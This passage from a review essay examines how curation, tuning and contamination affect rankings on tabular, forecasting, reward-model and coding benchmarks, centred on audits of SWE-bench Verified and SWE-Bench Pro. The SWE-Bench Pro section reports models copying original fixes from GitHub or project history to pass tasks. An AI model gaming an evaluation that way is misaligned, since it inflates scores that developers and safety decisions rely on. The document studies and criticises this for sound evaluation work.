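Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, went back to two influential suites and repeated part of the work. One was a set of 36 datasets that TabZilla's builders had picked from their 196 because models differed most on them. Tschalzev and colleagues kept the datasets and the train-test splits. They retrained XGBoost and a simple neural network with 100 tuning attempts each, where the original study had allowed at most 30 under tight time limits. They did this once with a single validation set and once with five-fold cross-validation, then put the new results into the original ranking:

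| Tuning | Neural network, average rank | Neural network, log-loss | XGBoost, average rank | XGBoost, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 10.79 | 0.96 | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| 100 attempts, one validation set | 6.09 | 0.40 | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 attempts, five-fold cross-validation | 2.10 | 0.34 | 1.77 | 0.34 |

Lower is better in every column. The neural network started more than five places behind XGBoost and finished a third of a place behind, which shows that the original gap came mostly from how the researchers had trained the two models. Part of the improvement in the last step comes from ensembling, because the cross-validated version averages the predictions of five trained models. The table does not show that a simple neural network beats CatBoost, since CatBoost and the other original entries kept their old, weaker tuning.

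The original study tried to explain the gap by properties of the datasets. Across its 196 datasets, the difference between the best neural network and the best tree-based model had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the number of rows. On the 36 selected datasets the correlation was 0.42, and with better tuning it fell to 0.05 with a single validation set and 0.22 with cross-validation. Another pattern, linking the gap to how closely individual features track the label, weakened from −0.90 to −0.16. Most of the difference that these properties had seemed to explain disappeared with better tuning. Several later papers compared new models only with TabZilla's published scores, so better tuning of older models might have produced at least some of the improvements they reported.

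None of this involves curation, but the second suite, the 2022 collection by Grinsztajn and colleagues, comes closer. Its rules removed easy datasets but left in some features that leak the answer, such as an alternative version of the label or information unavailable at prediction time. Earlier work had found three datasets with such leaks, and Tschalzev and colleagues found three more. They trained the same models with and without the leaking features, using 15 random splits per dataset. Without the leaks, every model did worse and their ranking often changed.

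This study is the closest thing in the tabular literature to an experiment on curation alone, because the models, tuning and splitting procedure stayed fixed while the data were corrected. It covers only four models and six datasets, and it reports effects separately for each dataset, so it does not show how much the average ranking over the whole suite would change.

Tschalzev and colleagues also changed how some datasets were prepared. They added the difference between two dates as a feature in a dataset about New York taxis, and treated ordered values as categories in one about electricity. Changes like these often helped every model and shrank the differences between them. A practitioner would try such changes after reading what the columns mean, so a curator who documents the columns affects the ranking even if the list of datasets stays the same.

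### Wider coverage with the same care

BeyondArena keeps TabArena's hand curation but covers more kinds of table. *Beyond IID* reports results for 11 models on its 142 datasets. Three are foundation models, which the researchers ran without tuning. For the others, they chose from 25 random settings.

Foundation models were significantly better than all other models on about half of the datasets. On another 20%, at least one of them matched the best conventional model, and on the remaining 42 datasets they were clearly worse. They did best on small tables with random splits, as on TabArena. But in the full suite, they trailed tuned trees and neural networks on large tables, on tasks split by time or group, and on tables with many columns or categories.

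Some of these losses arose because two of the three foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, could not run on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, so the researchers filled in the score of a default random forest. When they dropped those datasets, the foundation models closed the gap on several of the harder kinds of data. Size was still a real weakness, since TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 could run on the large tables but fell far behind on them.

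The kinds of data also overlap. Of the tasks split by time, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, so a model that performs poorly on large datasets will appear to perform poorly because of the time split. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from all these properties. Only two properties were significant, having more than 100,000 rows and being split by group. Someone who read only the average for time-based tasks would have wrongly blamed the time split. A suite needs both large and small tasks of each kind to separate the effect of size from the effect of the split.

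*Beyond IID* also uses Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking depends on choices other than the datasets. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that swap order between two rankings is (1 − tau)/2.

| Change to the experiment | Tau | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random test split on a grouped task, first example | 0.49 | 26% |
| Random test split on a grouped task, second example | 0.60 | 20% |
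| No special treatment of the group column, where each row has its own label | 0.43 | 29% |
| No special treatment of the group column, where a group shares one label | 0.81 | 10% |
| Probabilities recalibrated after training | 0.85 | 8% |
| Simpler encoding of long text | 0.89 | 6% |
| Random validation splits inside the training data | 1.00 | 0% |

The first two rows are direct evidence that a wrong test split can change a verdict, and choosing the split is a large part of what curators do. These rows come from two datasets that the researchers picked as examples, so they don't indicate the typical effect.

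The third row shows that the benchmark's finding that foundation models lose on grouped data depends partly on a processing step its builders chose. BeyondArena's standard procedure removes the column that identifies the group when each row has its own label, and otherwise replaces it with a numerical summary. This helped on average, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without it, and *Beyond IID* acknowledges that its results put that model at a disadvantage. The paper recommends that future work tune this step along with everything else.

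### Forecasting on old data and on fresh data

Time series forecasting offers the best natural experiment, because several teams have tested the same foundation models on suites with very different origins.

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built *GIFT-Eval*, a broad suite of 23 datasets with 144,000 time series in fields from sales to energy. Most of the data had been public for years, and they found that the training data of three model families, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, partly overlapped with the suite. In their first results, foundation models led in most fields, but neural networks trained separately on each dataset did better on transport data and on web and cloud computing data. Those networks were also stronger at longer horizons.

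Qiao and colleagues built TIME because they distrusted suites like GIFT-Eval. They argue that gains on GIFT-Eval have visibly slowed, and that nobody can tell whether small gains come from better modelling, noise, quirks of the data or contamination. Forecasting has no human score to show how much models could still improve, so a plateau is hard to interpret.

Results on TIME suggest that the age of the data does not fully explain why progress has slowed, because it slowed on this fresh data too. A model's score is its error divided by the error of a simple rule that repeats the values from one season earlier, so 1 means no better than the rule and lower is better. Among the 12 models tested, the best score was 0.788 for a model from May 2024, 0.718 for one from December 2024, 0.683 for one from May 2025 and 0.662 for one from October 2025. The score improved by 0.070 in the first seven months,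 0.035 in the next five and 0.021 in the last five. One possible reason for the slowdown is that some of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict.

On TIME, which uses data that models had rarely or never been trained on, Chronos-2 came first, TimesFM-2.5 second and TiRex third. The same three models led GIFT-Eval, also with Chronos-2 first, according to its developers in *Chronos-2* (2025). Their training data excluded the test portions of GIFT-Eval but included the training portions of some of its datasets. If this overlap explained Chronos-2's lead, the model should have ranked lower on TIME, but it still came first.

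A third suite, *fev-bench* (2025), has the same three models at the top. Chronos-2 is clearly first among 21 models, and TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to separate. The ranking barely changes when every field or every sampling frequency gets equal weight. Several people worked on both fev-bench and Chronos-2, a conflict of interest that would matter more if the other suites disagreed. TIME has a different one, since two of its builders work for the company that developed Toto, which came fourth.

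The agreement extends a little below the top. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports that the Moirai 2.0 model came fifth among 30 foundation models on GIFT-Eval for single-value forecasts and sixth for forecasts of a range. Among 12 models on TIME, it came fifth on both measures. In October 2026, the two largest models in *Timestral* (2026), Mistral's report on its own forecasting models, took the top two places on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench.

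GIFT-Eval, a suite of mostly old public data, and a carefully screened suite of fresh data have given much the same answer about which foundation model forecasts best. This agreement does not rule out contamination in GIFT-Eval, because if every leading model had seen similar public data, all their scores could be too high without any change in their ranking. The fresh suite is still the safer source for users who need to know the size of the errors.

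Even on TIME, the ranking depends on how the results are combined. The order above weights each task (a dataset paired with one forecast horizon) equally. When Qiao and colleagues instead weighted each series equally and grouped the series by their properties, TimesFM-2.5 overtook Chronos-2 on series whose statistical behaviour drifts over time, and Toto ranked third on those series but sixth on stable ones.

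### A suite on which foundation models lose

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a different verdict in *QUITOBENCH*. Their data record application traffic at Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, and had never been public, which rules out direct overlap with other models' training data. They chose 1,290 series so that eight statistical types, defined by trend, seasonality and predictability, appear about equally often. The benchmark is only partly curated by TabArena's standards. The source is known, but a program sorted the series into types, and Alipay does not disclose what the five channels in each series mean.

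CrossFormer, a neural network with about one million parameters, was trained on Alipay's earlier data and had the best average rank among ten models, at 2.86. Chronos-2, which has about 100 times as many parameters and had no training on these data, averaged 3.36. Taken at face value, this contradicts the lead of foundation models elsewhere.

The length of history explains much of it. Xue and colleagues gave each model 96, 576 or 1,024 past steps and weighted the three settings equally. The table shows the mean absolute error for each family:

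| Past steps | Foundation models | Neural networks trained on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.455 | 0.343 |
| 576 | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 | 0.245 | 0.299 |

For the series recorded every ten minutes, 96 steps cover 16 hours. A foundation model can't learn the daily cycle from less than a full day of input, whereas a network trained on the platform's data has already learned it. Without the first row, the foundation models would be ahead on average, 0.251 to 0.296. In TIME's experiments, Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 past steps.

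The mix of series also affects which model wins. Chronos-2 beat CrossFormer by less than 2% on each of the four types with strong seasonality. CrossFormer won on all four types with weak seasonality, and on one of them its error was about half as large (0.180 against 0.349). A suite with only strongly seasonal series would therefore have put Chronos-2 narrowly ahead. Xue and colleagues balanced the types so that the most common one would not dominate, as happens in GIFT-Eval, where one type makes up about half of the series. But equal weights don't suit every user, and a company whose traffic follows a daily cycle would want different ones.

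They trained one foundation model, TimesFM-2.5, on the Alipay data, and it still lost to CrossFormer. This run is hard to accept as a fair test. After training on 100 million data points, the model's error was 0.647, about twice the 0.319 it had with no training on these data. The two figures may come from different settings, but fine-tuning that doubles the error suggests a problem with the procedure.

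QuitoBench also agrees with the older suites more than its headline suggests. Its three foundation models finished in the same order as on TIME (Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex). Its traffic data resemble the web and cloud data in GIFT-Eval, one of the two fields where separately trained networks had already won in 2024. In that field, PatchTST, the best of those networks, had about half the error of the seasonal rule, while the best foundation model had about 72%. Among the models that Xue and colleagues compared on both QuitoBench and Timer, a group of old public datasets that forecasters have reused for years, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.865, and CrossFormer came first on both. The contrast between foundation models and trained networks thus seems to depend more on the application and the available history than on whether the data are old or new.

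### Reward models and answers that are harder to tell apart

Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The first RewardBench (2024), a broad benchmark for these models, draws mostly on existing datasets and tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new and harder data, and most of its questions have one good answer and three worse ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version.

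The drop may come partly from the change in format, from two answers per question to four, and not only from better data. Guessing scores 50% with two answers and 25% with four. Suppose a reward model prefers the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time, and so scores 90% on two-answer questions. If its mistakes were independent, it would beat all three bad answers only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, a fall of 17 points with answers that are no harder. But a model that misjudges one bad answer is likely to misjudge the others, so the format would lower the score by less than that. The average drop also doesn't show whether the order of the models changed, which a developer choosing a reward model needs to know.

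### Hand-graded work against a broad index

Curated and broad benchmarks disagree most about language models that do office and research work, though the evidence there is also the most limited. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

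The hand-graded tasks are few, and one organisation both set them and judged the results. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, an assumed but plausible figure, the 95% interval for the average gap over five tasks would be about ±18 points, so the interval around a 17-point gap would just include zero. Graders also differ in what they penalise, and a second organisation might weigh a missed finding against a clumsy chart differently.

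The gap could still be real. An index that averages many automatically scored tests rewards answers that a program can check, whereas Epoch AI's graders could mark a report down for missing the main point. But the two comparisons differ in their tasks, scoring method and number of tasks, so the result can't be attributed to careful task selection. Several outside graders could test whether the 17-point gap holds by marking both models' work, without knowing which model produced it, on a few dozen tasks from different organisations.

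## Does careful curation keep a benchmark sound once it is in use?

Curators usually check a benchmark once, but people use it for years while models improve and the questions and answers spread online. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects. Since 2024, engineers have reviewed versions of it by hand in four large efforts and found many faulty tasks each time.

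### How a bug report becomes a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can report a bug or request a change by opening an issue. A developer who fixes the problem submits the new code as a pull request, often with tests that check whether the code behaves as it should. SWE-bench, published in 2023, contains 2,294 resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

For each task, a model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, including those that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and those that passed both times.

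The tests therefore determine whether a solution counts as correct, although the developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code produces a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the model isn't given.

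### The review that produced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that such tasks made models look weaker than they were, so it recruited 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

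This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers faulted the tests in 61.1% of all the tasks reviewed and the issue text in 38.3%, with some overlap. About 540 tasks survived, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the hardest as it could. Its GPT-4o model's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, so the review probably removed unsolvable tasks and not just hard ones.

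Few benchmarks have been reviewed this carefully. In BeyondArena, for example, only one person checked each of about half the datasets. OpenAI still warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the more carefully reviewed tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

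The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a narrow test, which requires a detail of the original fix that the description doesn't mention. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to make diagrams of a program include its type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function the original developer wrote, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. A narrow test is closer to a wrong label definition than to a wrong label value, because it measures how closely a patch resembles the developer's own.

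Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for work that the description leaves out. In a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59% figure applies only to the 138 problems that o3, a strong model, had struggled with, though people often repeat it as if it described the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved regularly. Those are clearly solvable, though their tests may be too lenient.

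A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 14 problems lower. Higher scores are possible, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model could reach 89.8%. Any score above 83.6% must include passes on flawed problems, which a model could get by a lucky guess or by already knowing the original fix.

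### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Contamination means that a model was trained on a benchmark's problems or solutions. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training had supplied the detail missing from the description, so contamination helps most on the tasks with the worst tests.

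OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected.

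Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that share in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted when the model named something they had not yet told it. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiarity raises scores. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing its behavior. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Because these changes might have made the code harder to work with, they repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held up, although the models needed more steps. This makes familiarity the most likely cause of the drop, but the experiment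 cannot distinguish memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of a famous project, which an experienced programmer would also have.

Some tasks also contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check that found the solution in the issue text or comments for about a third of successful patches.

Contamination damages a ranking more than an impossible test does. If every model fails the same 82 problems, all the scores are too low but their order stays the same, whereas if some models have seen more of the answers than others, the order is unreliable. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened the problems for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged ones from the headline scores for its Opus 4.7 model.

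### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro as the successor. Its public set has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and people wrote a list of requirements for each task. Other organisations adopted it too. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, added it to a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). In eight months the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

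OpenAI published a second audit and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to July 8, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose instructions ask for a single space while the hidden test expects two.

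OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, since its GPT-5.5 model had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. But others also found serious problems. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a check of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The person who ran the check reported this to the project and got no reply.

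If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks impossible. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The arithmetic follows from OpenAI's figures:

| | AI-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if every broken task were impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is a lenient test | 30 | 69 |
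| Highest score if models pass all of those as well | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Even allowing for lenient tests, a gap of four or five points remains. To reach 80.3%, a model must also have passed at least 26 to 36 of the other broken tasks. It could have guessed the missing details from nearby code, remembered them from training or looked them up. There is direct evidence that some models look up solutions. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history.

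OpenAI uses such results in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Strict tests can hide an ability that a model has, while lenient tests and copied answers can exaggerate it. These errors may partly cancel in the total score, but nobody can tell by how much without checking individual tasks.

### Why reviewers miss flaws that models expose

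The 2024 review clearly improved SWE-bench. It removed about two thirds of the tasks, and the 2026 audit found flaws in 16% of the tasks OpenAI kept. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a single objection was enough to reject a task in 2024, while engineers examined only the difficult tasks in 2026.

Reviewers can easily miss a narrow test because they see one solution and must imagine the others. Capable models produce those other solutions. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests, which flagged 161 tasks. They then ran strong models on every task and looked for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. This second step flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

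Flaws also matter more as models improve, making a benchmark a worse guide to progress even when its tasks stay the same. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 334 problems, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, and the same 82 could account for up to 86% of them.

The same thing happened with CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which an AI agent must rerun a scientific paper's code and reproduce its results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either.

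### Repairing the tasks

Builders have tried several remedies, and each leaves some faults in place:

| Remedy | Helps against | Does not help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing tasks and issuing a new version | Unfair tests and unclear instructions | Memorised solutions | Engineers' time |
| AI-assisted audits of passing solutions | Lenient tests | Memorised solutions | Computing, plus checks on the auditor |
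| Fresh tasks | Contamination, until models train on them | Weak tests | Constant collection, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Privately written tasks | Contamination, while they stay private | Weak tests | Expert writers and graders |
| Retirement | People relying on outdated scores | Faults in the replacement | Loss of a long record of results |

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026 by Scale AI and Reflection AI, is the most thorough repair so far. Dan and colleagues changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Not all of these 480 changed or discarded tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense, because for 223 of them the only specific change was to the files that run the grading. Leaving out grading, environment and miscellaneous changes, 212 tasks, or 29% of the total, had faulty instructions or tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, and it comes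 from the benchmark's own developer, which had no reason to exaggerate.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits (a different set from OpenAI's 200), about two hours per task. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team never changed a test to match an instruction. If the test was at fault, they discarded the task.

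The repairs confirmed that many of the "hard" tasks had been unfair rather than difficult. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every model setup tried on the old version had failed 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the full set, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%, so the repaired benchmark is close to saturated. To separate models better, Dan and colleagues marked 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these tasks run from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two points, and the subset still does not separate the top four systems.

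V2 also blocks internet access while a model works and grades every patch on a clean copy of the project. This stops models from looking up the fix, but the fix may still have been in their training data, because the public fixes are all older than the models tested.

### Letting AI check the passes

OpenAI's first audit covered only problems a model had failed, so it could not find tests that accept bad patches. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined patches that had passed. For each one, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. A test counted only if the original solution passed it and the audited patch failed it. A second agent then checked that the description required the behaviour.

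| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Passing patches refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past fixes, screened by people | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Past changes, with written requirements | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

DeepSWE had the highest refutation rate of the three benchmarks, even though its builders wrote new tasks and tests specifically to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. Longer tasks have more requirements that a patch can miss, and handwritten tests can still fail to check some of them. The comparison is rough because the DeepSWE patches came from many models, while the others came only from GPT-5.6.

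The refutations are stronger evidence than an AI model's opinion because anyone can rerun the tests, but the tests still depend on a model's interpretation of the task description. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that reuses each new test on every patch for the same task. Only about half of its refutations matched those of the full audit, mainly because some descriptions were ambiguous. The cheaper version cost about $4,000 on three benchmarks, 85% less than the full audit, so the full audit cost roughly $9 per patch.

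V2 may share this weakness. Its engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and strengthened the tests for one, but did not write new tests for the rest, so some of the patches behind the 99.4% score may be incomplete.

AI can also find tests that are too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set with the same format as SWE-bench. Two AI models had to support each finding with a working patch that followed the instructions but failed the tests. They identified 1,091 tasks with overly strict tests, or 48%, and agreed on 963 of them. Repairing the tasks was harder than finding them, and only 184 of 588 attempts produced a task that passed a repeat audit without giving away the solution.

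### Fresh and private tasks

Several benchmarks limit contamination by collecting tasks created after a model's training ended. SWE-bench-Live does this with new GitHub issues, and TIME took a similar approach to forecasting by using datasets that models had rarely seen. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that new tasks can have weak tests, and that a model's lower score on a newer benchmark doesn't prove it had memorised the older one, because the tasks differ too. The protection is also temporary, since the next generation of models may train on the new tasks.

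Another way to start again is to set a harder task. Yang Liang (2026), in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a Chinese trade-press article, describes SWE-sweep, a benchmark released in October 2026. It gives a model a whole project, and the model must find and fix the bugs without any description of them. The best model fixed 9.5% of the 4,100 bugs. But the bugs come from the history of 100 public projects, so models may already have been trained on the fixes.

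Privately written tasks avoid this for as long as they stay private. OpenAI gives its own GDPval as an example. Experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of flaws that public audits found in SWE-bench.

### Maintenance and retirement

TabArena's curators planned from the start to maintain it like software, with version numbers, written procedures for changes and a team of maintainers from several institutions. Erickson and colleagues point out that earlier tabular benchmarks were rarely maintained after publication, and that later ones copied their faults. The first version would have taken about 15 years to compute if run sequentially. The team publishes every model's predictions, so anyone testing a new model has to run only that model. Several maintainers also develop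 models that appear on the leaderboard, which gives outsiders a reason to check their decisions.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would help with such checks. Each leaderboard would publish its audit results, the requirements hidden in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, that subset could leave out the 82 flawed problems.

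*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. It recommends that developers who retire a benchmark tell users of their plans, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, but none covers retirement, because all 24 benchmarks were still active. The three maintenance criteria are that somebody has recently checked that the code runs, that users can report problems, and that there is a named contact. A benchmark could meet all three even if its developers left faulty tasks in place.

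A benchmark can stay in use after an influential user abandons it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but researchers were still testing new models on it that autumn.

Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a benchmark just because the leading models score alike. After they corrected CORE-Bench, the five best agents all scored between 97.4% and 100%, but the tasks still revealed other differences. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them with one piece of agent software and 51.3% with another. In repeated runs, a group of agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. A corrected benchmark can therefore help users compare cost, reliability and software even when it no longer ranks models by accuracy. Contamination limits these uses too, because a model that has memorized a fix will look faster and cheaper than it would on a new bug.
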